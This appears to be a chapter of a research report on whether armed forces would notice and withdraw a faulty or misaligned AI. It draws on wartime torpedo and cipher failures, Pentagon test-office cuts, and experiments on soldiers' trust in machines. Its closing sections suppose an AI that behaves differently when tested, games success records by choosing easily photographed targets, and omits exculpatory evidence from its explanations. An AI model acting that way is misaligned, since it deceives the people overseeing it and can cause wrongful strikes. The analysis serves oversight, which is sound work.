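Even careful operators may be unable to correct a fault that was in their software when they received it. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had accidentally moved steering control from one touch screen to another and believed they had lost it. American accident investigators blamed poor training and oversight, but also found that the design of the screens had made the mistake more likely. The navy later decided to bring back physical throttles.

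Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, uses such accidents to argue that both Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory neglect how armed forces buy software. Contractors often write it with little input from the people who will use it, so the causes of an accident can lie in design decisions made long before a crew uses the software. If that is right, the carrier is a poor model for AI. A sailor can stop a landing because he can see the danger, but nobody on a ship can inspect how a company trained a model. The navy could, however, include experienced sailors in the design process and let them reject designs.

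*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that many Chinese experts had published misgivings about using AI in war before it was trustworthy enough. They feared that it might start or escalate a war, kill civilians or target China's own troops. They also doubted that the Chinese military's standards and testing were adequate. Some of these experts may not be serving officers, and they may not decide what the military buys.

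The army was seeking AI while experts were listing reasons to distrust it. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied thousands of the army's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 for signs of what AI it wanted for command, intelligence and targeting. An army may doubt a system, buy it anyway and test it hard. But published caution is weak evidence that anyone would withdraw an AI in the middle of a war.

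### Who can remove a safeguard

Congress created the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing in 1983 because the armed services were not testing their weapons well enough (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). The services had good reason to want weapons that worked, and they had seen many fail in two world wars, but Congress still thought they needed an outsider to check.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He said this would save $300 million a year, and that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, shows that the office's authorized civilian posts fell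 from 89 in May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026.

The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, although GAO says several factors contributed. The auditors found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast tracks for new weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

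Hegseth's cuts show how quickly a leader can weaken a safeguard, but he made them nine months before the war with Iran, so they aren't evidence of how fighting affects caution. The office survived because Congress had written it into law, but Hegseth could remove anything the law didn't specifically require. GAO has since asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee the fast-track programmes. Directive 3000.09 has even less protection, because it is the department's own policy, and Hegseth's team for removing barriers can waive requirements that aren't in statute.

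Military culture did not stop any of this, but it could limit the damage where officers can see a fault and fear that it will make them lose a battle. It is much less reliable when the fault is hidden or when, as with the nuclear locks, the safeguard might interfere with fighting. For a misaligned AI, more therefore depends on whether somebody has the job, the staff and the legal authority to look for the fault and report it.

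The Pentagon is building an organization where it could create such a job. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and other autonomous weapons should begin operating by October 2027. Its planners are consulting Congress about its powers, but they write in their memo that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate.

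## Wartime warnings about one's own torpedoes, ciphers and spy communications

The closest historical parallels to the testers' report are warnings that a country's own equipment was failing or leaking secrets. In the Second World War, American submariners reported that their torpedoes did not work, and German and British officers had reason to think the enemy was reading their ciphers. In 2008 a contractor warned the CIA about a system it used to communicate with its spies. All these warnings were true, but the Americans took nearly two years to fix their torpedoes, the British took ten months to fix their ciphers, and the Germans never fully fixed theirs. None of this equipment had aims of its own, but its users, like a war cabinet with a suspect AI, had to consider that something they relied on might be at fault.

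### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the newest American submarine torpedo when the United States entered the war in December 1941. Its designers wanted it to run beneath a ship, where a magnetic exploder would sense the hull and set off the warhead. Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, explains that torpedoes were expensive, so the navy never fired a production model at a real target before the war. It used dummy warheads with a camera pointing upwards, and counted a run as a success if the torpedo passed under the ship, so a torpedo that ran much too deep could pass.

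In December 1941 the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and hit nothing. As other crews reported similar failures, the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedoes, blamed the captains. The navy removed several of them for incompetence or timidity, and Cox thinks some deserved it. Either bad aim or bad torpedoes could explain a miss, so further misses did little to show which was at fault.

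In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Australia, tested how deep the torpedoes ran, using a method that didn't depend on anyone's aim. He had a large fishing net strung across a bay, and the crew of the *Skipjack* fired three unarmed torpedoes through it. According to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*, two torpedoes set to run at 10 feet made holes at 25 and 18 feet, and one set at zero made a hole at 11 feet. The Bureau objected that Lockwood had not balanced the test torpedoes properly. He corrected this and got the same result, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. By then American submarines in the Pacific had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production.

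Correcting the depth exposed two more faults, one in the magnetic exploder and one in the contact exploder, which was supposed to detonate the torpedo when it struck a hull. The depth fault had hidden the other two. Suppose, for example, that crews fire 100 well-aimed torpedoes and 60 run too deep and pass harmlessly under their targets. Of the other 40, 20 explode too early and 20 hit, but 10 of those that hit fail to explode.

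| | Too deep | Explode early | Hit but fail | Hit and explode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the depth repair | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| After the depth repair | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The repair more than doubles the successful hits, but it also more than doubles the early explosions and the duds. A crew who saw only the failures might think the repair had made the torpedo worse.

Nearly all the captains who suspected the magnetic exploder asked permission to switch it off, and their superiors refused. Some switched it off anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets in their reports to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. The refusal encouraged the people who knew most about the fault to hide how they were using the weapon. Soldiers who secretly worked around a faulty AI would leave similarly misleading records.

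Lockwood, who had since taken command of the Pacific Fleet's submarines, also had evidence from decoded Japanese radio reports that American torpedoes were exploding too soon. The Japanese had no stake in the dispute between the captains and the Bureau. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the fleet's commander, accepted Lockwood's evidence and ordered the magnetic exploders switched off on June 24, 1943.

In July the *Tinosa* fired eleven torpedoes that failed to explode under nearly perfect conditions, according to Zimmerman (2013). Lockwood's men then fired live torpedoes at an underwater cliff and dropped others, with dummy warheads, onto a steel plate. They found that the contact exploder was most likely to fail when a torpedo hit squarely, so good aim made a dud more likely. The historian Clay Blair, whom Zimmerman quotes, wrote that the navy took 21 months of war to isolate all three major faults.

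The submariners quickly suspected their own torpedoes, which supports the idea that danger makes people alert. But they had no authority to change the torpedoes, and the Bureau, which did, was thousands of miles from the enemy. The Bureau was not especially alert to the enemy either. In 1940 it dismissed an accurate naval intelligence report about a superior Japanese torpedo because it believed the Japanese could not have built a better one than America's. Overconfidence in its own engineering explains both this mistake and its misplaced trust in its own torpedo better than fear of Japan does.

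The navy also took precautions with its air-launched torpedo, the Mark 13, before it understood what was wrong. It made pilots fly low and slowly so that the torpedo would survive hitting the water. Tests after the Battle of Midway in 1942 showed that this made the torpedo hit the water at a flatter angle and damaged it more. Flying slowly had also made the pilots easier to shoot down. Restricting a suspect AI could likewise do harm if nobody knows what the fault is.

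### German inquiries into Enigma

The German armed forces encrypted many of their radio messages with a machine called Enigma. After conquering Poland in 1939, they found deciphered German messages among captured Polish papers. They reacted sensibly at first. *Der Fall WICHER*, an article by the American codebreaking official Meyer, describes how they studied the machine and concluded that there was a weakness in how they told recipients the setting for each message. They changed that method in 1940 and made the machine's wiring more complicated.

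The investigators realised that an enemy might exploit the old procedure with a special machine or a long punched-card operation, but they doubted that the Poles had gone to so much trouble. Later in the war, two captured Polish officers confirmed that Poland had read Enigma before 1939. They couldn't explain how, because the young mathematicians who did the work had kept the details secret. German experts concluded that the Poles had read some old messages and that there was no current danger.

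Those experts also kept evidence from one another. An army officer held on to the Polish papers because of bad feeling between his office and the armed forces high command, so the high command's own expert never saw them. Meyer thinks the army probably never told the navy about them. Naval investigators may therefore have judged later suspicions without the best evidence that anyone had ever broken Enigma.

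The German navy's suspicions about its cipher grew in 1943, when Allied aircraft and ships kept appearing where its submarines, the U-boats, met to refuel. In August a German agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading messages to U-boats. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a wartime American study, quotes the naval staff's war diary, in which the staff called this "very improbable" but recorded an order for a careful check. The navy left the question open and went on blaming radar and traitors.

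Radar was a reasonable explanation, because Allied aircraft did use it to find U-boats. The Allies also located U-boats by taking bearings on their radio transmissions. On March 30, 1944, the Germans deciphered an American estimate of one U-boat's position. It was very accurate, because the Americans had read the U-boat's message six days earlier. But they could have worked out nearly the same position from a bearing on that transmission, so the estimate did not reveal that they were reading U-boat messages.

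The American study considered how the evidence looked to the Germans. U-boats reported Allied forces at 21 of the 48 major meetings held between September 1943 and March 1944. If ordinary patrols had a 0.2 probability of finding each meeting, independently of the others, the chance of 21 or more discoveries was less than one in a thousand. If the probability was 0.4, the chance was about one in three. German officers believed Allied patrols were almost everywhere, so 21 discoveries seemed unremarkable to them.

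That explanation was least convincing in the Indian Ocean. In February and March 1944 the Allies sank two supply ships there, the *Charlotte Schliemann* and the *Brake*. A U-boat captain who saw the second sinking radioed, "Presumably provisionings have been systematically compromised." Within days, the German navy was sending U-boats emergency settings based on the names of crew members. This could stop an enemy who had captured a list of settings, but not one who was working them out mathematically. A full investigation then concluded, or at least implied, that radio bearings and analysis of signal patterns could have led the Allies to the ships.

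Ratcliff's *Search for Security* examined several of the navy's surviving investigations and found that the investigators used flawed methods and dismissed rather obvious signs that their ciphers had been broken. They blamed Allied agents and, above all, superior Allied radar and other location technology. According to *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of her later book, German codemakers accepted that the ciphers had been broken only in 1974, when the British government announced it.

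Meyer gives a less damning account. He points out that from 1943 the Germans acted as though someone was reading Enigma. They banned the most secret information from it, spread messages over many keys and investigated everyone who might have access to them. In late 1942 the air force's chief signals officer had already called the machine only "50 percent secure" and forbidden operational orders by radio. On this reading, the Germans were very suspicious but mostly suspected people, as Angleton did. Their precautions made Enigma harder to break but left its basic weakness in place.

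The two accounts are compatible, because Ratcliff explains why the investigators never found the fault and Meyer describes how much they worried anyway. The case is a good example of danger misdirecting suspicion, but it supports the discounting thesis less well, since the Germans didn't ignore the danger.

The Allies also tried to obscure the evidence that they were reading German ciphers. They tried to have an aircraft "discover" a U-boat before they attacked it. According to HistoryNet, the British repeatedly urged the Americans not to attack so many refuelling meetings, in case the Germans guessed that their ciphers were broken. Admiral Ernest King, head of the US Navy, refused, arguing that holding his forces back would only make the Germans more suspicious.

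In 1944 the German navy told a young lieutenant named Frowein to study Enigma's security. Within months he showed that an enemy who correctly guessed 50 letters of a message could recover the key. The navy ordered changes to the machine, but they came too late. Earlier inquiries had looked for ways the Allies could have found a particular U-boat, and there were always several. Frowein had the narrower question of whether anyone could break the machine, which he could answer by trying to break it himself.

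### Britain's convoy cipher

While the British were reading Enigma, the Germans were reading Naval Cipher No. 3, which the British and Americans shared for messages about Atlantic convoys. Joseph reports in *Revealed* (2002) that the Germans broke it in March 1942 and that Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, had discovered this by August. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, did not replace the cipher until June 1943.

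The historian Ralph Erskine told Joseph that the Admiralty knew the cipher was vulnerable but couldn't quickly produce and distribute a new one. He also blamed poor organisation and divided responsibility. Bletchley had assigned only two people to the security of British naval ciphers, and one of them was its busy director. Erskine rejected money as an excuse, because printing new code books cost very little compared with losing a ship. In the threshold rule, F was small and M was large, so the navy should have acted on much weaker evidence than it had. If Joseph's dates are right, the main failure after August 1942 was that the navy acted slowly on the warning, rather than that it disbelieved it.

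The Americans had to discover the problem largely for themselves. In February 1943, U-boats suddenly changed position and caught a convoy that had just received orders to avoid them. Eight days later, the navy's codebreaking office, OP-20-G, warned Admiral King's headquarters. But its own history, *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, shows that the office had no access to the Allied messages it needed to prove its suspicion.

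In May the American codebreakers deciphered a German order that placed a convoy at 43°57′N, 48°25′W at a particular time. They then got access to the convoy files and found an escort ship's message that placed the convoy at 43°56′N, 48°27′W at the same time. The two positions are less than two nautical miles apart, and the German figure was only the middle of a chart square. American and British commanders accepted the evidence, and a new cipher came into use on June 10.

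OP-20-G later listed at least 39 confirmed or suspected leaks to U-boats between January and June 1943, and nearly all of the identified ones came through this cipher. After the change, it recorded only two confirmed leaks that year. The leak certainly helped the U-boats, but Joseph goes too far in linking the delay to losses throughout 1942, since Bletchley didn't know about the leak until August. The Germans also tracked convoys by studying the regular pattern of Allied radio traffic.

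*Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, another American naval history, describes a "natural reluctance" to make complicated and expensive changes without undeniable proof. Such proof depended on German carelessness. If the U-boat command had disguised its sources better, the Americans might have waited longer to make the changes, though the convoys would have been in just as much danger.

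### The CIA's lost agents in China

From late 2010 to 2012, Chinese security services destroyed much of the CIA's network of agents in China. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the agency's sources, and Foreign Policy reported in 2018 that it had executed about 30. Both figures come from unnamed current or former officials. The two countries were rivals, not wartime enemies, but the agency had to decide whether a person or a machine had exposed its agents.

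Some investigators looked for a traitor, while others suspected the secret internet system that agents used to send messages. Careless meetings were a third possibility. According to the Times, the CIA's counterintelligence chief, Mark Kelton, at first resisted the idea of a traitor, partly because the FBI had once wrongly suspected a friend of his. His reaction was understandable, but the FBI's earlier mistake wasn't evidence about whether there was a traitor in the China case.

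The main suspect was Jerry Chun Shing Lee, who had left the CIA in 2007. In 2012 FBI agents searched his luggage and found notebooks with the real names of CIA sources. In 2019 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to give China defence secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 19 years in prison. Court records show that Chinese intelligence officers had offered him money and given him assignments. Prosecutors did not prove that he handed over the agents' names or caused their deaths. Former officials told Foreign Policy that China had caught some agents whose identities he could not have known.

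The evidence against the communications system is also strong. Foreign Policy reported that the CIA gave new, untested sources a temporary version, separate from the one its trusted agents used. After the losses began, experts from the FBI and the National Security Agency tried to break in and found that someone with access to the temporary version could reach the main one. China could therefore have reached the main system starting from one double agent's device.

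John Reidy, a contractor who worked with CIA sources in Iran, had warned the agency in 2008 about its communications. Yahoo News reported in 2018 that Iran later exposed the system and arrested agents there, and that Reidy lost his job in 2011. He called this retaliation for his warnings, while his employers cited a conflict of interest. Public versions of his complaint are heavily censored, so it is hard to tell how precisely he described the fault that mattered in China.

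Outsiders later showed that the system was easy to find. For a Reuters investigation in 2022, researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, started from a single website and used public records to identify 885 sites that they were confident the CIA had used. A hostile intelligence service could have done the same. The public evidence establishes that there was a serious flaw and a conspiracy, but not how many deaths each caused. Both could have contributed, so finding one was not a good reason to stop looking for the other.

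### When people suspect their own equipment

Armed forces have sometimes acted faster. Meyer reports that the British Army changed all its cipher systems after capturing a German radio-interception company in North Africa in 1942. The same year, the United States gave its military attaché in Cairo a cipher machine after learning that the Germans were reading his messages. Meyer does not say how long either change took. He concludes that people generally need a shock before they adopt a completely new cipher.

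These were easier cases than Enigma. Captured German files could show directly what the Germans had been reading, and one attaché needed only one new machine. In Germany, a new rotating part for Enigma was ready for production in February 1943, but officials put off a decision because they still considered the machine secure. They later ordered 12,000 of the parts, which were nearly complete when the war ended. If they had equipped even the U-boats in 1943, they would have had a tested replacement and needed much less proof before changing the other machines.

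The Allies also looked for faults without waiting for a disaster. According to Times Higher Education, Ratcliff found that they set up specialist teams to attack their own ciphers. Their success against Enigma had encouraged this, because they had learned what a determined enemy could do. The teams did not save the convoy cipher in time, but they had a better chance of finding a fault than an inquiry begun only after a suspicious sinking.

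The Bureau of Ordnance judged its own torpedo, and some of the German experts who vouched for Enigma had helped to improve it. They knew the equipment best but had the most to lose if it was faulty. Frowein's work shows that an organisation can find faults in its own equipment if it asks someone to try to break it rather than defend it. A war cabinet could ask its AI supplier for technical help but leave the verdict to testers whose careers don't depend on the product.

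A test like Lockwood's would be harder to run on an AI, because an AI, unlike a torpedo, might recognise that it was being tested and change its behaviour. The Allied teams are a closer model, since they studied messages their own side had actually sent. Testers could compare an AI's wartime reports with later evidence from photographs, prisoners or troops on the ground.

Intercepted enemy messages would help detect only some of an AI's faults. The Germans revealed that they were reading the convoy cipher by acting on what they read. If an AI pursued aims of its own, the enemy might not know and so could not reveal it. But suppose the AI reported that it had helped destroy an enemy radar station, and the station's crew were still sending routine messages a week later. Those messages would be evidence that the report was wrong, even if the crew didn't know the AI existed.

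## Experiments on whether soldiers trust machines too much or too little

Soldiers can be wrong to doubt a machine, though the submariners who doubted the Mark 14 torpedo were right. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. This was algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's good advice or preferring a human source of equal quality. The opposite error, automation bias, is following a machine's bad advice. It contributed to the Patriot batteries' attacks on allied aircraft in 2003. Operators could pass either error on to the leaders they report to.

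Research on civilians gives reason to expect either too much trust or too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, even when they had seen the algorithm do better overall. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people generally preferred advice from an algorithm, but that experienced professionals relied on it less than lay people did and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

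### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each cadet played five easy rounds and five hard ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. The cadet gave an answer, received advice in most rounds from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and they randomized whether its advice was right.

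The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university and had done the same task in a 2022 survey of nine countries. The main results come from the easy rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
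| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, in 3.9% of all the rounds counted compared with 9.0%. But those rounds include ones in which the advice was right. The last row comes from a regression that uses only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Its figures are about twice as high, and are better estimates of how often a faulty machine would mislead people.

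The two groups seem equally likely to reject correct advice, but that result is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues counted a rejection whenever the advice was correct and the participant did not switch answers. They acknowledge that participants may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust of the AI. The totals also suggest that many of the people counted as rejecting the advice had probably agreed with it from the start.

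The cadets played 1,180 easy rounds, and by design four in nine, or about 524, should have come with AI advice. The table has 516 rounds, which is close to that number, so it probably covers all the easy rounds with advice. About 258 of these would have had correct advice, and 229 of those count as rejections. It is hard to believe that the cadets disagreed with correct advice 89% of the time.

The practice rounds, in which the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, allow a rough correction. If the cadets did equally well in the easy rounds, about 199 of their 258 first answers already matched the correct advice. They kept about 30 of the other 59 answers, so they rejected correct advice about half the time when it contradicted them. By the same calculation, the public rejected it about 80% of the time.

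On these assumptions, the cadets were better than the public both at resisting wrong advice and at accepting right advice. That would mean they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more likely to keep their first answer. The practice rounds had no time limit, so the cadets may have done worse in the test. But even if they were right only 60% of the time, they would have rejected about 72% of the right advice that contradicted them, which is still less than the public rejected.

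It isn't clear that military training explains the difference. The cadets came from one American academy, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. Members of the public did the task three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Their practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice. Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

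The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as less tested, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The description made little difference to the young members of the public. Relying on claims about testing is sensible when they are informative, but here they were not, because the researchers made both advisers wrong equally often. Leaders would get the same reassurance about a misaligned AI that had behaved well in its tests.

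The nine-country survey could also be relevant to ministers, who may know a little about AI without being experts. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) covers all 9,000 adults who took part. It estimates that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI.

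Half the AI's advice was right, so this curve shows how much people relied on the AI, not how often they were wrong to. Its upper end is also uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions about AI correctly. If the curve applies to ministers, a short briefing on AI could make them more trusting rather than more careful.

### Israeli soldiers and recommended strikes

Approving an air strike is a more serious decision than identifying an aircraft. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky built a realistic copy of a targeting decision-support system, software that gives commanders recommendations, and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, shows that they considered both errors possible.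 Soldiers might defer to AI because it seemed objective, or avoid it because they worried about its limits and about who would answer for mistakes.

According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine. The gap was especially clear when the strike would do a lot of harm to civilians, but it disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. The researchers found avoidance of the machine and no sign of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

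The finding is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically approve whatever a computer recommends. The participants were military personnel from a country that had recently used such systems in war, and the sample was far larger than in the West Point study. But the comparison shows only which source soldiers prefer, and soldiers who prefer human analysts could still trust the machine too much. Suppose they approve 70 of 100 strikes that analysts recommend and 60 of 100 that the machine recommends, when only 40 in each group are justified. They trust the machine less than the analysts, but they have still approved at least 20 unjustified strikes that it recommended.

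Soldiers who require more evidence before acting on a machine's advice may be no better at telling its good advice from its bad advice. Their caution could still save lives when the machine recommends killing people, but it could lead to deaths if they dismissed a correct warning that a building was full of civilians.

Participants' feelings about the enemy may have mattered too. A reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) summarizes the study and lists vengefulness towards the adversary among the traits associated with approving more strikes. This account is second-hand, but it fits the earlier evidence that angry people turn to aggressive policies sooner. A vengeful officer might approve a machine's target because they want to strike, even if they don't have much faith in the machine.

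The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes experiments in which participants decided whether to use lethal force in realistic simulations. The researchers observed what participants did instead of relying on surveys. They concluded that people may not always give an AI's information any weight, although most researchers assume that they do. If people often ignore this information, an AI that warns soldiers of nearby civilians might prevent few mistakes.

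### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the armed forces choose many of their generals and admirals. Unlike cadets and ordinary soldiers, these officers may later decide whether an army keeps an AI. In October 2023, Lushenko asked them to imagine a large war in which the army used a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. A computer randomly varied nine features, including the AI's precision, its independence from human control and the number of civilians killed.

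Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, Lushenko wrote for the Modern War Institute, which produced more than 800 ratings. Civilian deaths mattered most. Officers rated a technology about 1.2 points lower when it caused the most deaths than when it caused the fewest. Other differences were smaller, at about 0.4 points each:

- They trusted the most precise version more than the least precise one.
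- They trusted a fully autonomous version less than one that shared control with people.
- They trusted a version under international regulation more than an unregulated one.

One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

Lushenko also expected officers to trust an AI more if China or Russia had adopted it, because they would not want to fall behind. He found no such effect. Of these experiments, his came closest to testing whether a rival makes officers trust their own AI more, and the result counts against the discounting thesis. But the study had so few officers that it could have missed a small effect. The enemy's adoption of AI was also only one line in a list of nine, and reading that line is very different from losing a battle to an army that uses AI. Some officers trusted the technology less if a rival had adopted it, in one case because China might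 have worked out how to counter it.

Lushenko applies his results to AI that advises leaders on strategy, but the officers were rating technology that an army used on the battlefield. They may feel differently about software that helps plan a campaign. The list also told them how precise the AI was and how many people it had killed, which they would not know when deciding whether to adopt a real system. A misaligned AI could also have every feature they trusted.

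Younger officers may be less demanding of AI. In November 2023 Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 university students training to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. After the testers' report, a general might therefore want to withdraw an AI that the lieutenants wanted to keep.

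### Twenty seconds per target

Reports from the war in Gaza seem to contradict the Israeli experiments. In early April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and the news site Local Call published an investigation of an Israeli system called Lavender (Sharma, *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*). According to Responsible Statecraft, Lavender gave every Gazan a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. This Is Beirut's *Algorithms, Lavender and the Art of War* relays accounts from military personnel who approved targets within seconds and made few or no changes. One source reported spending about twenty seconds.

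*Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a commenter on Schneier's post, mentions these reports and says that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. One person could review them all in about 206 hours at twenty seconds each, while ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly a month for 26 people working eight hours a day. If the reports are right, the number of targets did not force the army to review them so quickly, because it could have found a few dozen more reviewers.

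Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, also doubts parts of the reporting on Israeli systems. It says machines are much more likely to find patterns in the data, while people create the actual targets. Commanders would probably want several human sources to check a target, which would use up some of the time the AI had saved.

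Defenders of the Israeli military stress that commanders make the final decision. Mimran, who took part in deliberations about targets, wrote that commanders may disregard the recommendations of another system, Gospel, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE also says that commanders decide, but it calls automation bias a notable challenge. Commanders' right to reject recommendations doesn't show how often they did so. The accounts of hasty approval come mostly from unnamed soldiers, and the defence comes from people sympathetic to the army or close to it, so neither settles how carefully operators checked.

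The experiments and the reports could both be right. Participants in a study know that researchers are watching, and they have no other work competing for their attention. An operator in a war may have a queue of targets and a commander who has already decided how many errors to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that the results depend on how an army uses its model, including the score it requires and the confirmation it seeks from other sources. An operator who approves a target in twenty seconds because those are the orders may not trust the machine at all. Kahn and colleagues treat this as an organizational failure rather than automation bias, but they did not test it.

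Leaders may also not know they are relying on a machine. According to the NZ Herald, several Israeli intelligence officers had long worried that machine learning hid underlying flaws, and reports to senior leaders did not show how the intelligence was obtained. Participants in the experiments always knew whether advice came from an AI. A minister who reads an unlabelled report can't be averse to the algorithm behind it, and won't connect the report with a warning that the algorithm is misaligned.

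Armies can become dependent on AI even if their soldiers dislike it. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI that finds 50 in a day. If commanders approved 90% of the analysts' targets but only half of the AI's, in a year they would still attack 90 targets from the analysts and more than 9,000 from the AI. Smaller staffs can also make armies dependent. Kahn and colleagues report that, with the Maven system, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Twenty sceptical people can't redo the work of 2,000, so they would have to trust the AI or do without most of its targets.

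### Distrust of errors and suspicion of aims

Soldiers can doubt that a machine is accurate without suspecting that it has aims of its own. Kahn and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with several statements about AI, then subtracted the percentage who disagreed with each statement from the percentage who agreed.

| Statement | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | +36 | +16 |
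| AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −7 | +27 |
| AI is sinister | −33 | +7 |

The cadets worried more than the public about danger and accuracy, but most of those with an opinion disagreed that AI was sinister. That attitude is reasonable toward software that makes ordinary mistakes, though it might leave them less prepared for a misaligned system. However, "sinister" is a loaded word, and a cadet could reject it while accepting that training can give an AI the wrong goal.

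Doubting an AI's accuracy and doubting its goals lead people to check different things. An officer who worries about errors will look hardest at blurred photographs and garbled intercepts. But suppose training has taught an AI to recommend strikes that its users will record as successes. It might recommend empty warehouses, which are easy to photograph in ruins, and neglect mobile rocket launchers. If every warehouse really belonged to the enemy, the officer would find no errors, and the problem would be discovered only if someone asked why the AI kept choosing warehouses.

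None of the experiments tested a system that deceives its users. In the aircraft task, the AI was wrong at random, whereas a deceptive AI would tend to mislead people when they couldn't check. Kahn and colleagues left the hard rounds out of their main analysis because one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the advice. Excluding those rounds was sound for measuring automation bias, but a deceptive AI would be most dangerous in them.

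The AI in the aircraft task was also wrong half the time, whereas a misaligned system might work well for an army for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest a similar problem. If people lose trust in a machine when they see it make mistakes, they may abandon an error-prone but honest AI and keep a misaligned one that makes few visible errors.

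None of the experiments put people in danger. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the stresses of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep. The *Vincennes* crew, who thought they were under attack, wrongly rejected their system's information. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, rightly rejected a computer's report of incoming missiles, as Sharma recounts. Two famous cases can't show whether people in danger more often trust machines too much or too little. The crew and Petrov also had to consider only whether the machine was mistaken, not whether it was working against them.

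Explanations look like a promising remedy, because they removed the Israeli soldiers' aversion to the machine. According to the study's abstract, which Schneier reproduces, explanations also led the soldiers to evaluate its advice more thoughtfully. But a misaligned AI that supplies its own explanations could use them to make bad advice more convincing. It might list three intercepted calls that link a man to a militant group and leave out a fourth that clears him. All three calls would be real, so checking them would not reveal the deception.

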